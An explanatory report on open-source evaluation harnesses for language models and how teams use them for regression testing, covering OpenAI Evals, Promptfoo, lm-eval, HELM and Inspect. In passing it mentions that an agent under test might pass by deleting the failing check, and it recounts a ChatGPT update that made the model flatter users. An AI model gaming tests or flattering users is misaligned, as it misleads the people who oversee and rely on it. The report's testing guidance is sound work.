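# Open-source evaluation harnesses for language models and their use in regression testing

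## What an evaluation harness is and what a regression test is

An evaluation harness is software that runs test cases through a language model, scores the outputs and reports the results. A language model is a program that takes in text and produces text in reply; ChatGPT and Claude are built on such models. Researchers and companies use harnesses because it is impractical to read thousands of answers every time something changes. Many harnesses are open source, so anyone may inspect, run and alter the code.

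One common use of an evaluation harness is to look for regressions, which are declines in previously acceptable behaviour after a change. A regression test is a check for such declines that users repeat after every change.

### One test case, from prompt to run log

Suppose someone is building a geography tutor and wants to know whether the model behind it can name capital cities. A test case consists of one input, "What is the capital of France?", and the information needed for scoring, here the word "Paris". Many harnesses call a test case a sample. The harness puts the input into a prompt, perhaps with an instruction to reply in one word or with a few solved examples, and sends it to the model. It also sends settings such as the temperature, a number that controls how random the choice of words is. The model returns the output "Paris serves as France's capital."

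A grader then turns that output into a score. The simplest grader is a few lines of code. If the code requires an exact match with "Paris", the answer scores 0. If it looks for "Paris" anywhere in the text, the answer scores 1, but so would "It is certainly not Paris." A person would grade both answers correctly, but slowly. A model grader, which is a second language model instructed to judge the first one's answer, would usually grade them correctly too, though it costs more than code and makes its own mistakes. This practice is often called LLM-as-a-judge. For longer answers, the person or model may use a rubric, which is a list of criteria, often weighted.

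Finally, the harness records the configuration, prompt, output, score and times in a run log. After running every test case, it computes an average. The dataset, prompting method and grader together make up one eval.

A test score can depend as much on the grader as on the model. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on the CORE-Bench tests. A researcher then found that the grader rejected "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…", that some task descriptions were ambiguous, and that some tasks involved chance, so nobody could reproduce them exactly. The same model scored 95% after Anthropic fixed these problems and used a less restrictive set of tools around the model, so the grader was not the only cause of the low score.

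In *Towards Evaluation Engineering*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 57 open-source harnesses and found that they share the same sequence of steps: install the software and supply the access keys; specify the model, data and grader; run the evaluation; score the results; and report them. They also classified 16,560 user-reported problems. The most, 41.4%, arose at the specification stage, where a harness has to connect to models and datasets that other people maintain. Only about 8% were wrong calculations, but these are easy to miss because nothing crashes. One harness wrongly gave a Llama model nearly perfect scores for summarising, and the error was noticed only when a user compared the result with published figures. Because the count leaves out errors that no user has noticed, the true share of wrong calculations may well be higher.

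### Benchmark and harness

A benchmark is a published set of test cases with a scoring rule. MMLU, for instance, is a large collection of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects. The harness runs the benchmark by calling the model, handling errors, applying the scoring rule and adding up the results. One harness can run hundreds of benchmarks, and several harnesses can run the same benchmark.

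Different harnesses can give the same model different scores on the same benchmark. Users of OpenCompass and lm-eval, for example, reported different MMLU scores for one model, which Zhao and colleagues trace to differences in prompt templates and scoring logic. Scores can also differ within a single harness. On TriviaQA, a benchmark of trivia questions, lm-eval gave Llama-2-7B a score of 0.615 with one backend (the software that loads and runs the model) and 0.070 with another. A benchmark score is therefore incomplete without the name and settings of the harness.

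Engineers also use "harness" for the tools and prompts that let a model act as an agent, as in the coding program Claude Code. The word does not have that meaning in the rest of this report.

Shared harnesses are fairly new. Early evaluations used ad hoc scripts, which other people found hard to rerun. Common benchmarks came before shared harnesses, with ImageNet for images in 2009 and GLUE for language in 2018. The research group EleutherAI first released lm-eval in 2021. Stanford University followed with HELM in 2022, OpenAI with Evals in 2023, and the British government's AI safety institute with Inspect in 2024.

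### Regression testing in ordinary software

Regression testing is much older than language models. In *Regression Testing Minimisation, Selection and Prioritisation*, Yoo and Harman (2010) describe its purpose as giving confidence that a change has not harmed what already worked. The simplest method is to rerun every existing test, which they call retest-all. Most of their survey covers alternatives for when that takes too many resources: removing redundant tests, selecting the tests that touch the altered code, or ordering tests so that those most likely to reveal faults run first.

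*Testing Overview*, Bender's chapter in Google's book on software engineering, gives an example of a very small test. The test runs a calculator program to subtract 5 from 2, and passes if the result is −3 and fails otherwise. Real tests are longer, but they also compare the output for a known input with an expected output, so no human judgment is needed to decide whether they pass. Engineers collect thousands of these tests into a suite and run it whenever the code changes.

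Google's own history suggests why engineers use regression tests. At one point in 2005, more than 80% of releases of the program that answers its search queries contained bugs that affected users and forced engineers to undo the release. The team's technical lead then required tests with every code change, and within a year the number of emergency releases had halved, although the team was making more changes than ever. This is one company's account of one team, with no comparison group. The practice spread through Google, where all of a project's tests must pass before engineers may submit new code or release it.

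### Three assumptions that language models break

The calculator test works because subtraction has one right answer, the calculator gives the same answer each time, and its code changes only when its programmers change it. None of these conditions holds for an application built on a language model.

A prompt can have more than one right output. "The capital of France is Paris" and "Paris serves as France's capital" are equally correct but worded differently. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (Commey, 2026) gives this example and adds a harder problem, which is that often nobody has written down what a good answer is, and a short reply that suits one user leaves another without what they needed. Testers therefore check properties of the text instead of its exact wording. For this, *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes running a frozen set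 of high-value test cases and comparing the results with earlier ones to find new factual errors, weaker refusals or leaks of sensitive data, ignoring differences in wording.

In medicine and law, correctness also depends on a domain standard, the rule the profession uses to judge an answer, such as a clinical guideline or the law in force in a jurisdiction. That standard can change while the test case stays the same. The same problem occurs in software testing, where Yoo and Harman's category of "obsolete" tests includes those whose expected output no longer fits the specification.

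A language model can give different outputs for the same input because it usually generates text partly at random. Small differences can remain even with the temperature at zero. As *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out, a test may therefore pass in one run and fail in the next although nobody has changed the system. This also happens with ordinary software, and Google reported in 2016 that about 1.5% of its test runs gave such "flaky" results. Engineers treat flakiness in ordinary software as a fault to track down, but some variation is part of how a language model works.

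Most developers use a model through an online interface run by its provider, who can replace the model without changing the interface. Ma, Yang and Kästner (2024) note in *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?* that OpenAI had updated the model behind the name "gpt-3.5-turbo" twice by November 2023, with no change visible to the developers who relied on it. Developers can often request a snapshot, a dated version of the model that stays fixed. This helps only while the snapshot is available, and four of the five models in the study already had a retirement date.

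Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, contrast this with the usual practice for software libraries, where each version has a number and the developer decides when to adopt it. Their evidence is thin. They ran 25 prompts by hand on several Claude models, three to five times each, and saw a database function from Claude Sonnet 4 pass every test one day and fail one the next. They suspect the provider changed something without notice, but with so few runs, ordinary randomness would explain it just as well, and the two are hard to tell apart. Yoo and Harman had already raised the worry about outside components, in their case "black-box" parts that programmers bought from other firms, but a language model may do most of an application's work.

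These differences change what a failed test means. One failure in the calculator suite points to a bug. With a language model, some test cases will flip (change score in either direction) between any two runs, and a few flips may mean nothing. Ma and colleagues therefore propose grouping test cases into slices that share a feature, such as topic, user group or severity, and alerting the team when a slice's score moves beyond a threshold relative to a baseline. The baseline is an earlier run of the same regression suite, the set of test cases the team reruns after every change.

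### Ranking models, deciding on a release, watching a live system

People use the same software for three different jobs, and a setup that suits one may be poor at another.

Ranking models is the most familiar use of a harness. A researcher runs many models through the same published benchmarks and lists the scores. In the survey by Zhao and colleagues, 40.4% of harnesses were suites of this kind. The questions have to be hard, because a question that every model answers correctly doesn't help rank them. Regression testing needs questions that the model already answers correctly. Anthropic advises that tests of new capabilities should start with a low pass rate and regression tests should stay near 100%, so that any drop is easy to see. Once a model reliably passes a capability test, the test can move into the regression suite.

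A release decision concerns one proposed change to one application, and the change may be as small as a few lines in a prompt. Commey added generic, helpful-sounding rules to the prompt of a system that answers questions from supplied documents and must cite them. With Qwen 2.5 7B, the system passed 26 of 30 test cases before the change and 9 after it. Commey had expanded the 30 cases mechanically from a smaller handwritten set, so they resemble one another, and the size of the drop is no guide to other systems. A developer would still want to discover such a drop before users do.

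Chishti and colleagues propose using such results as a gate with explicit thresholds. In their example, a coding assistant must have a pass rate above 95% on database code, valid formatting in every structured output and no security violations. They acknowledge that they set the thresholds in their own trial by intuition.

A gate can also let a bad change through. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes how the company added an instruction to keep answers short, tested it internally for several weeks, saw no regressions in the evals it ran, and released it on April 16, 2026. Users complained about quality. When engineers ran a broader set of evals, one showed a 3% drop, and the company had removed the instruction by April 20. In May 2025, OpenAI gave a similar account of an update that had made ChatGPT flatter its users. The evals before release had generally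 looked good, and so had a trial with a small number of users. In both cases the tests ran properly but did not cover the behaviour that went wrong.

Monitoring a live system is a separate task from testing proposed changes, because quality can decline even when no one has proposed a change to the model or the prompt. A team can rerun its regression suite against the live system on a schedule, or sample real conversations and grade those. Real conversations contain questions that the test authors didn't think of, but they are harder to grade because they have no reference answers.

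Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* shows the kind of fault that tests before release can miss. In August 2025, a fault began sending 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers. A routine load-balancing change later increased the share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on August 31. The company's evals did not detect the decline that users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Anthropic decided to run quality evals continuously on its production systems.

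*Rethinking Testing for LLM Applications* (2025) warns that, without a standard framework for regression tests, teams often discover a decline only weeks or months after deployment. Of the 57 harnesses that Zhao and colleagues examined, only four could sample live traffic and only five could raise an alert when scores dropped between runs. Teams using most of the others have to build their own alerts.

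## What OpenAI's Evals library provides

OpenAI has used the name Evals for both an open-source library and a hosted product. The library, released in March 2023, runs on developers' own computers. The hosted product was part of OpenAI's developer website, where customers stored their tests and ran them on OpenAI's servers. In June 2026 OpenAI announced that it would close the hosted product. The library is older and simpler, and small enough to examine part by part.

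When OpenAI released *Evals*, it said that its staff used the library to find shortcomings in models and prevent regressions, and that customers could use it to track performance across model versions. OpenAI also hoped that outsiders would contribute benchmarks. An early README (the project's introductory page) lists more basic functions: generating prompts from a dataset, measuring the quality of the answers, and comparing results across datasets and models.

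### The data file, the registry entry and the grader

To build an eval, a developer writes two files. The first holds the test cases in JSONL, a format with one record per line. Each record has an "input" field with the messages to send to the model and an "ideal" field with the reference answer or a list of acceptable ones. A question asking for the capital of France would be one line, with "Paris" as the ideal answer.

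The second file is a registry entry in YAML, a plain-text format for settings. It gives the eval's name and description and specifies which data file and grader to use. The full name includes a version. In OpenAI's SQL example, the short name "spider-sql" points to "spider-sql.dev.v0", where "dev" is the portion of the dataset and "v0" is the version. If someone corrects a faulty reference answer and changes the version to v1, readers can tell that the old and new scores came from different tests. This only works if people remember to change the number. A user who types the short name gets whichever version the entry points to at the time.

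For questions whose right answers vary little, such as multiple choice, OpenAI recommends graders made of ordinary code. Match passes an output that begins with the reference answer. Includes passes an output that contains the reference answer anywhere. FuzzyMatch passes an output if either text contains the other. With "Paris" as the reference answer, they give these results:

| Output | Match | Includes | FuzzyMatch |
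|---|---|---|---|
| Paris serves as France's capital. | pass | pass | pass |
| The capital of France is Paris. | fail | pass | pass |
| It is certainly not Paris. | fail | pass | pass |
| Par | fail | fail | pass |

Match is safest when the model is instructed to give only the answer. FuzzyMatch can mark a fragment of the answer as correct, so "200" would pass when the answer is "2008".

The library has model-graded templates for open-ended answers. A template combines the question, the reference answer and the output into a prompt for a grader model, which chooses a label from a fixed list, such as "Correct" or "Incorrect". With one common setting, the grader reasons step by step before it chooses. OpenAI advises developers to check a model grader against human judgments before using it at scale, and to use a different model from the one that wrote the answers.

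### Testing a whole application

Developers usually want to test a whole application, not just the model inside it. A geography tutoring app, for example, might consult an atlas, draft an answer and then shorten it. To support this, OpenAI added the "completion function", a piece of code that receives a prompt and returns text. The code can produce that text in any way, such as through a chain of prompts or an agent using tools, without changes to the test cases or graders.

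A completion function can also call another company's model. In March 2024, a developer at Thought Eddies (2024) used one to run Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus through OpenAI's library. The function moves the system prompt (the standing instructions) from the list of messages to a separate field, as Anthropic's interface requires. It then sends the request with a limit of 1,024 tokens (word pieces) and returns the reply. After adding a short registry entry, the developer could test Claude with one command.

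This flexibility creates a problem for regression testing. Developers set the token limit in their own code, but the library's run log identifies the completion function by name. If someone raises the limit, the outputs may change while the name in the log stays the same.

The library has two commands. `oaieval` runs one eval, and `oaievalset` runs a named group of them, which could be a regression suite. OpenAI suggests running evals as part of continuous integration, the automatic checks that engineers run on each code change. In OpenAI's walkthrough, however, `oaieval` finishes by printing a score and the log's location. Teams have to add their own step to compare the score with a baseline or block a release when the score falls.

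### The SQL example

OpenAI's walkthrough includes a complete run from March 2024. The eval tests whether a model can write SQL, the language in which programs query databases. It has 194 test cases from Spider, a published benchmark, and each consists of a description of some database tables, a question about them and a reference query written by an expert. OpenAI ran 25 of the cases on gpt-3.5-turbo with this command:

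`oaieval gpt-3.5-turbo spider-sql --max_samples 25`

The run took about 16 seconds. The grader marked 20 answers correct and 5 incorrect, for a score of 0.8, and the library logged 75 events.

The eval uses a model grader, but the command and the logged configuration name only one model, gpt-3.5-turbo. The console shows 50 requests for the 25 test cases, which fits one request for each answer and one for each grade. The 75 events also fit an answer, a grading reply and a verdict for each case. So gpt-3.5-turbo almost certainly graded its own answers. In the same walkthrough, OpenAI advises using a different model for grading, although it also calls self-grading "a viable strategy".

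The eval also never runs the SQL. OpenAI acknowledges this in the registry entry, warning that the grader may reject correct queries or accept wrong ones. Two differently written queries can return the same rows, and the surest way to check is to run both on the database.

The five failures suggest that this matters. One question asks which professionals live in Indiana or have carried out more than two treatments. The reference query makes two lists and merges them, while the model's query makes one list with an "or" condition. As long as each professional has a unique ID, both return the same people. Three more of the rejected queries may also be right:

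- The model looked up Anguilla by its country code, AIA, instead of by name. This works if the table uses the standard codes.
- It counted distinct airline names where the reference query counts rows. The totals differ only if a name is missing or appears twice.
- It joined a table that it did not need. The result is the same as long as every document's template appears once in that table.

In the fifth case, the answers probably do differ. The question was how many countries have a republic as their form of government. The reference query counts only those listed as exactly "Republic", while the model's query would also count a "Federal Republic". The question's wording allows either reading.

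In its brief comments, OpenAI treats the unnecessary join as a real error that the eval caught and attributes a few of the other failures to minor differences in syntax. It then suggests that such failures may call for model grading, although the eval was already using model grading.

If four of the five rejected queries are correct, the score should have been 0.96. The reported score could also be too high, because a grader that rejects correct queries may also accept wrong ones, and the walkthrough includes no similar review of the 20 passes. A developer who cares about correct results would do better to run the queries on a test database and compare the rows, and to use the model grader only for answers that code cannot check.

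Reference answers can also be wrong. The walkthrough shows how to have GPT-4 write new test cases, and prints five about a database of cars. Two of the five are the same question, about the average horsepower of cars made in the USA, with the same faulty query as the reference answer. The query matches car IDs with manufacturer IDs, but the table description links cars to manufacturers through a separate table of models. A team that added this case to its regression suite without checking it could penalise a model for a correct answer.

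However, the 0.8 score did not come from those five cases. The console output shows that `oaieval` loaded the data file supplied with the library, and the logged prompts contain a different instruction from the one in the walkthrough's example. A reader who skipped the log could easily attribute the score to the test cases printed above it.

### What the run log holds and leaves out

The log is a JSONL file. The first record holds the configuration: the eval's full versioned name, the type of grader, the names of the data file and grading prompt, a seed (20220722), the limit of 25 cases, the exact command and the time. The next record holds the final counts. The events follow, each with a time and the ID of its test case. They include every prompt in full, every output and every verdict.

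The case IDs are the most useful part of the log for regression testing, because a developer can use them to match the cases in two runs, list those whose grades changed and read the outputs side by side. The first three cases in the log are numbers 88, 82 and 25, so the library did not just take the first 25 in the file. The log also includes the grading prompts, which is how OpenAI was able to print the reference queries next to the rejected ones.

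The log identifies the model only as "gpt-3.5-turbo", a name that OpenAI has pointed at different snapshots over time. The configuration has no temperature, and the seed controls the library's random choices, not the model's choice of words. The log lists the data file and grading instructions by name only, with no fingerprint to show whether anyone has edited them since. It also lacks the library version and a separate entry for the grader model. The library saved the log in a temporary folder, which many computers clear automatically, so it is easy to lose.

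Even with a fuller log, this run could not be repeated indefinitely, because OpenAI's *Deprecations* page lists October 23, 2026 as the shutdown date for gpt-3.5-turbo.

### What became of the public registry

OpenAI planned to crowdsource evaluations through the registry. Outsiders could submit a data file and a registry entry, and everyone who installed the library would receive them. Contributors released their work under the MIT licence, and OpenAI reserved the right to use their data to improve its products.

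Those terms give a company good reason to keep its regression suite out of the registry. If the test cases end up in a model's training data, the model may pass because it has seen the answers. A company can use the library without publishing anything. In the SQL run, `oaieval` loaded the entries supplied with the library and also a folder in the user's home directory, where a company can keep private evals.

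OpenAI later stopped accepting evals that included custom code. Activity then appears to have slowed. As of May 2025, the code had last changed on December 18, 2024, according to Ecosyste.ms, a service that tracks open-source projects. The repository had 145 open issues and more than 16,000 stars, which GitHub users give to projects they like. OpenAI had not archived it, which would have made it read-only.

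More recent evidence is weak. The software directory Enterprise DNA lists the last update as April 14, 2026, but it gathers its entries automatically and does not specify what changed. OpenAI also has a separate repository, *Frontier Evals*, for testing the capabilities of its most advanced models. The original library therefore looks neglected but not withdrawn. A team can still build on it, but will probably have to fix problems itself.

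### The hosted product and its end

The hosted product had much the same parts as the library under different names. OpenAI's example is a program that sorts IT support tickets into "Hardware", "Software" and "Other". The developer first defines the fields in each test case (the ticket's text and the correct label) and the "testing criteria", which are the graders. The developer then uploads a JSONL file of test cases and starts a run with a chosen prompt and model. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI releases Evals API for systematic prompt testing*, developers could do all this from their own programs as well as on the website, and test other companies' models if those accepted requests in OpenAI's format.

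The record of a run was better than the library's log in one respect, because it included a dated model name and the number of tokens used. However, OpenAI's sample record gives the model as gpt-4.1 in one place and gpt-4o-2024-08-06 in another, probably because someone updated only part of the page.

The main difference between the hosted product and the library was that OpenAI stored the hosted product's definitions, data and results. For a time, OpenAI preferred customers to use the hosted product, and a note at the top of the library's walkthrough recommends it. On June 3, 2026, OpenAI announced that the hosted product would become read-only on October 31 and shut down on November 30. Teams that had followed the earlier advice had just under six months to move again. The notice covers the website, the API and the graders used with them, but not the open-source library.

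OpenAI's table of retirements listed the hosted product as "Read-only" in mid-November, so the first step did take place. The shutdown itself probably went ahead too, but this is an inference from the timetable. A note that OpenAI added in June to *Introducing AgentKit* (2025), its announcement of tools for building agents, gives November 30 as the date from which Evals would be unavailable. *OpenAI Evals Shutdown* (Gonzales, 2026), an article dated December 1, still described the shutdown only as scheduled.

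Gonzales warns that, for teams that had not moved in time, a test that never ran can be harder to notice than one that failed, especially if the pipeline still approves the release. The remedy is to make the pipeline stop when results are missing and to check that the expected number of cases were graded.

### Moving to Promptfoo

OpenAI recommends that customers move to Promptfoo, an open-source program for testing AI applications and red-teaming them, which means deliberately trying to make them misbehave. In its migration guide, OpenAI (2026) describes the move as rebuilding each eval by hand in a configuration file. Prompts, test cases and the choice of model have direct equivalents in Promptfoo, and graders become checks called "assertions". Developers can keep the file next to the application's code, so that changes to the tests have the same kind of history as changes to the code.

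Developers moving an eval to Promptfoo have to recreate each grader, check that it behaves as before, and set up any tools, agents or custom connections that the old eval relied on. Earlier runs on OpenAI's website do not carry over.

At least one customer found the instructions confusing. In *Deprecation notice*, on OpenAI's forum, cboisen described looking for a button to export an eval as a ready-to-run Promptfoo configuration and finding only a JSONL download. Another user explained that the JSONL file contains the results of a finished run, which are useful for comparison but not enough to rebuild the test. The migration guide now describes only the manual method, with a note that this method does not depend on an export feature.

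Scores may change after the move even if the application has not. OpenAI warns that similarity graders, which measure how close an output is to the reference answer, may give different scores in the two systems. It says model graders in particular need validation before anyone uses them to decide whether an application has regressed. A different grader model or a small difference in the grading prompt can change the verdict on the same answer. The application's outputs will also vary, as they do between any two runs.

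A team that saved its old outputs can separate these causes. Suppose an application scored 88 out of 100 in the hosted product and 84 in Promptfoo. The team can run the new graders on the 100 old outputs. If those now score 85, the graders account for three of the four lost points and the new outputs account for one. The team should also read the cases where the old and new graders disagree, because disagreements in opposite directions cancel out in the total. After that, the team should use a fresh Promptfoo run of the version already in use as its baseline, not the old 88.

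### Who controls Promptfoo

OpenAI had a commercial interest in Promptfoo when it recommended the tool. On March 9, 2026, three months before it announced the end of hosted Evals, OpenAI (2026) said it had agreed to buy Promptfoo and would build the technology into Frontier, its platform for companies that use AI agents. The deal was then still subject to the usual closing conditions.

Promptfoo's founders, Webster and D'Angelo, wrote in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI* that more than 350,000 developers had tried the tool and 130,000 were active each month. Many of them will want to compare OpenAI's models with competitors' on their own tests, and OpenAI is now set to own the tool they use to do it. OpenAI could gain an advantage by supporting its own models' new features first, or by choosing default settings and grader models that happen to suit them, without falsifying anything.

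Promptfoo's founders have promised that it will remain open source and continue to support a range of providers, and OpenAI has said that it will keep building the open-source project. Open code protects against hidden favouritism, because outsiders can read it and carry on with their own copy if they dislike a change. It protects less well against neglect. OpenAI's own Evals library is also open source, yet by May 2025 nobody had changed its code for more than four months. Keeping Promptfoo open source doesn't guarantee how many people will work on it or how soon it will support a competitor's next model.

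A slight bias towards OpenAI would matter little to a team that tests changes to its own prompt with the same model and graders, since it would affect the runs before and after the change about equally. It would matter more to a team deciding whether to switch from an OpenAI model to a competitor's. That team can choose the grader model itself, write out the settings instead of accepting the defaults, and repeat the comparison in a second harness. Either team would benefit from keeping its test cases, reference answers and past outputs in its own plain files, which would make the next migration easier.

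## How other open harnesses differ

There are dozens of open alternatives to OpenAI's evaluation harnesses. Three of the best known are lm-eval from EleutherAI, HELM from Stanford, and Inspect from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). They differ mainly in how much their developers decided in advance.

| | lm-eval | HELM | Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the developers fix | The default prompt and scoring method for each benchmark | The benchmarks and what to measure on each | The basic parts of a test and the format of the log |
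| What the user decides | Which benchmarks to run | Which models to run, and any extra tests | The data, the way of answering and the grader |
| What a run stores | Scores and, on request, every output | Settings, requests, outputs and results for each case | A detailed log, including the steps an agent takes |

### Task files in lm-eval

EleutherAI wanted lm-eval to let people run any benchmark on any model. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) explains that lm-eval does not rank benchmarks by importance but does specify how to run each one. When a benchmark has been run in different ways, the maintainers follow the procedure that model developers agree on. If there is none, they use any official code, and failing that, common practice among evaluators. One reason is that outsiders often cannot use a model in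 the form its developer tested, so they have to copy the developer's procedure to get comparable scores. A private regression suite has no published score to match, so its team can use the application's own prompt, as long as the test stays the same between runs.

In lm-eval, an eval is called a task, and a developer usually defines it in a YAML file. A task for the geography tutor might look like this:

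```
task: capital_cities
dataset_path: json
dataset_kwargs:
  data_files:
    test: capitals.json
test_split: test
output_type: generate_until
doc_to_text: "Question: {{question}}\nAnswer:"
doc_to_target: "{{answer}}"
metric_list:
  - metric: exact_match
metadata:
  version: 1.0
```

The two "doc_to" lines take the question and the reference answer from each record in the data file. EleutherAI's *Concepts & Architecture* explains that a filter can clean up the output before scoring, for example by extracting the number from a sentence.

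The last line of the file is the task's version number. According to EleutherAI's *Task Configuration Reference*, contributors should raise this number after any breaking change and describe the change in the task's README. As with OpenAI's Evals library, this depends on contributors remembering to do it.

A task file can also set how many times to run each test case, with a default of once. With more runs, lm-eval can combine the answers by majority vote, but this may hide growing unreliability, because a case the model gets right three times out of five scores the same as one it gets right every time.

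Some of lm-eval's backends load an open model on the user's computers, and others send requests to a commercial provider, so users can run the same task file with either kind.

EleutherAI's *lm-eval 0.4.12* (2026) saves a run log only if the user requests one. The `--output_path` option saves the scores, and `--log_samples` adds the individual outputs. The results also include an identifier for the code version and details of the computing environment, according to EleutherAI's *entry points* page.

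Another option, `--use_cache`, stores the model's answers so that an interrupted run can resume without repeating requests. It is risky when checking whether a provider has changed a model. If the provider has replaced the model under the same name, a run that reuses the cache will score the old model's answers and show no decline.

The May 11, 2026 release of *EleutherAI/lm-evaluation-harness* added five benchmarks and several backends, including one that connects to more than 100 providers through a single gateway (Sutawika, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2026).

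The same release fixed errors in existing tasks, and some of these fixes could change scores. In GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, lm-eval had been deleting bracketed text from the answers. In RACE, a reading-comprehension test, it had been omitting the question body from the prompt. The median function had been returning an arbitrary score instead. After an upgrade, the old application therefore needs a new baseline run, as it does after a move to Promptfoo. The same applies to version 0.5, for which EleutherAI's *Migration Guide* describes a new scoring pipeline.

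### HELM's prescribed tests

Stanford's researchers chose the benchmarks for HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models), whereas EleutherAI leaves that choice to users. HELM's tests, called scenarios, each represent a use of a model, such as answering questions or summarising news.

Stanford researchers introduced HELM in 2022 and ran 30 models on 16 core scenarios. Where possible, they measured seven things on each scenario: accuracy, calibration (whether the model's confidence matches how often it is right), robustness to small changes in the input, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency. Developers had been publishing scores on different benchmarks, which made their models hard to compare, so the researchers ran all the models on the same tests.

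For regression testing, HELM's range of measurements is more useful than its standard scenarios. A new prompt might leave accuracy unchanged but make the answers slower or more offensive, and a team that measures only accuracy would miss this. A team can learn little about a geography tutor from a standard scenario that tests news summarising, but users can write their own scenarios in Python. HELM also has a medical version, MedHELM.

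HELM stores a run's settings, requests, outputs and statistics for each test case in separate files, so a developer can compare two runs one case at a time.

HELM and Inspect were probably still active in 2025, because both appear in the survey by Zhao and colleagues, which included only projects with activity in the previous 12 months and collected problem reports up to January 6, 2026. A team choosing between them in late 2026 should check the date of each project's latest release and how quickly its maintainers answer problem reports.

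### Two ways of getting an answer

A harness can test a model's knowledge without having it write anything. Language models assign a probability to every possible next token, so the harness can append each possible answer to the question and check which one the model assigns the highest probability.

Most answers contain several tokens, so the harness multiplies their probabilities or, equivalently, adds their logarithms. For a question *x* and an answer *y* made up of tokens *y*₁ to *y*ₘ, the formula is:

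log P(*y* | *x*) = log p(*y*₁ | *x*) + log p(*y*₂ | *x*, *y*₁) + … + log p(*y*ₘ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₘ₋₁)

The answer with the highest total counts as the model's choice. This method tends to favour short answers, because every extra token lowers the total. Suppose the question is which city was Brazil's capital just before Brasília, and the options are Salvador and Rio de Janeiro. The model gives "Salvador" a probability of 0.18. It gives the three tokens of "Rio de Janeiro" probabilities of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.9, which multiply to 0.162. The harness therefore takes Salvador as the model's choice and marks it wrong.

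One remedy is to divide each logarithm by the length of the answer. "Salvador" has 8 letters, which gives −1.71 ÷ 8 = −0.21. "Rio de Janeiro" has 14 characters including spaces, which gives −1.82 ÷ 14 = −0.13. Rio de Janeiro now has the higher score, so the harness marks the model's answer correct. lm-eval offers both scores, as "acc" and "acc_norm", and a team has to use the same one in every run.

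How the answer options are presented and scored also affects results. Biderman and colleagues tested GPT-NeoX-20B on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. The model scored 72.4% when they compared the probabilities of the full answers, but 26.5% when they listed the answers in the prompt and compared the probabilities of the letters A to D. Most questions have four options, so the lower score is close to guessing.

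The other method is to let the model write an answer and then grade the text. This is closer to what users experience, but the score can depend on formatting as well as knowledge. For example, an exact-match grader that expects "Paris" will reject a correct answer written as a full sentence.

Comparing probabilities is useful for regression testing because it avoids the randomness of generating text and can reveal a decline before any answer changes. If the probability of the right option falls from 0.9 to 0.6, the model still passes, but a developer who checks the probabilities can see the drop.

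This method does not work with many commercial services, because the harness needs the probability of text that it supplies itself. Chat services usually return the model's text but withhold or limit access to probabilities. EleutherAI lists its backends for OpenAI's chat models and Anthropic's models as supporting only text generation, and the gateway to more than 100 providers has the same limit. Open models run on the user's own computers support both methods, as do a few services, including OpenAI's older "completions" interface.

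Models that reason before answering cause a further difficulty, because a harness that compares probabilities usually reads them straight after the question, before the model can reason. Since May 2026, lm-eval has not let users combine its "thinking" setting with this method. Earlier versions allowed the combination and failed without warning.

Some projects now score only the text that models generate. Silva, Gomes and Branco (2026) did this in *CLARIN-PT-LDB* for a public ranking of models in European Portuguese, even for yes-or-no questions. They chose this method because it works with any model, suits any kind of question, and resembles the way people use chatbots.

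Most teams testing an application should also score generated text, since that is what their users read. Biderman and colleagues point out that scoring generated text and scoring probabilities can give different results for the same model. A team that moves from an open model to a commercial one therefore cannot keep a baseline that used probabilities, and must first rerun the old model and score its generated text.

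### Inspect and tests of agents

UK AISI's Inspect is well suited to testing agents, which are models that take actions as well as answering questions. An Inspect test has a dataset, a solver (the code that produces an answer to each test case) and a scorer that grades the answers. For the geography tutor, the solver could send one question to the model and return the reply. For an agent, it could run a long loop in which the model chooses an action, receives the result and chooses again.

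In a test that involves repairing a bug in a small program, the agent needs tools to read files, edit them and run commands. The harness has to carry out each action and return the result to the model.

The harness should do this in a sandbox, an isolated environment that it can discard afterwards. Inspect can use Docker containers, which behave much like small separate computers. A sandbox protects the tester's files from a mistaken command and gives every test case the same starting point, so that a file left by one attempt doesn't affect the next.

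The grader can then run the repaired program to see whether it works. But an agent might pass by deleting the failing check, so a developer needs a record of the agent's steps as well as the result.

Long tasks can magnify small declines in per-step reliability. An agent that must complete all 20 steps of a task, with a 99% chance of success at each, will finish about 82% of the time (0.99²⁰). At 98% per step, it will finish only about 67% of the time. Real agents can often recover from mistakes, so the effect is usually smaller.

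Agents can also get stuck repeating steps without making progress. Inspect lets users limit the messages, tokens and time used on each test case. A token limit helps control cost, since most providers charge by the token. These limits are part of the test, because an agent with twice as many tokens may solve more problems.

Time limits can create false regressions. If a provider's servers are slow, more attempts will run out of time and the score will fall, even though the model is no worse. Inspect has a separate limit on working time, which excludes time spent waiting for an overloaded provider. A team should still count cases that hit a limit separately from wrong answers.

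Logs of agent runs can be very large. UK AISI's *Log Files* describes two formats, plain JSON and a compressed format that is typically an eighth of the size. The viewer can open compressed logs one test case at a time, so even a huge log loads quickly. Developers can use the functions in UK AISI's *inspect ai.log* to list earlier logs, newest first, and filter them by details such as the model's name. This makes it fairly easy to write a script that finds the last run and uses it as the baseline.

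Most harnesses are not built for this kind of test. In the survey by Zhao and colleagues, 28.1% of harnesses supported agents that act over several steps, and 33.3% could record those steps. The 28.1% includes harnesses for robots and game-playing programs, so the share that can test a language model with tools is probably lower.

### What goes wrong in 57 harnesses

Zhao and colleagues took 45 harnesses from a public list of machine-learning tools and found another 12 by searching GitHub. Each project had at least 500 stars. Two of the researchers read the documentation and ran some of the software to work out what each harness could do.

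They then collected 19,638 "issues", which are the bug reports, requests and questions that users post on GitHub. Of these, 16,560 concerned the running of evaluations. The commonest causes were:

| Cause | Share of issues |
|---|---|
| The harness lacks a feature that users need | 24.3% |
| The documentation is missing, incomplete or out of date | 20.3% |
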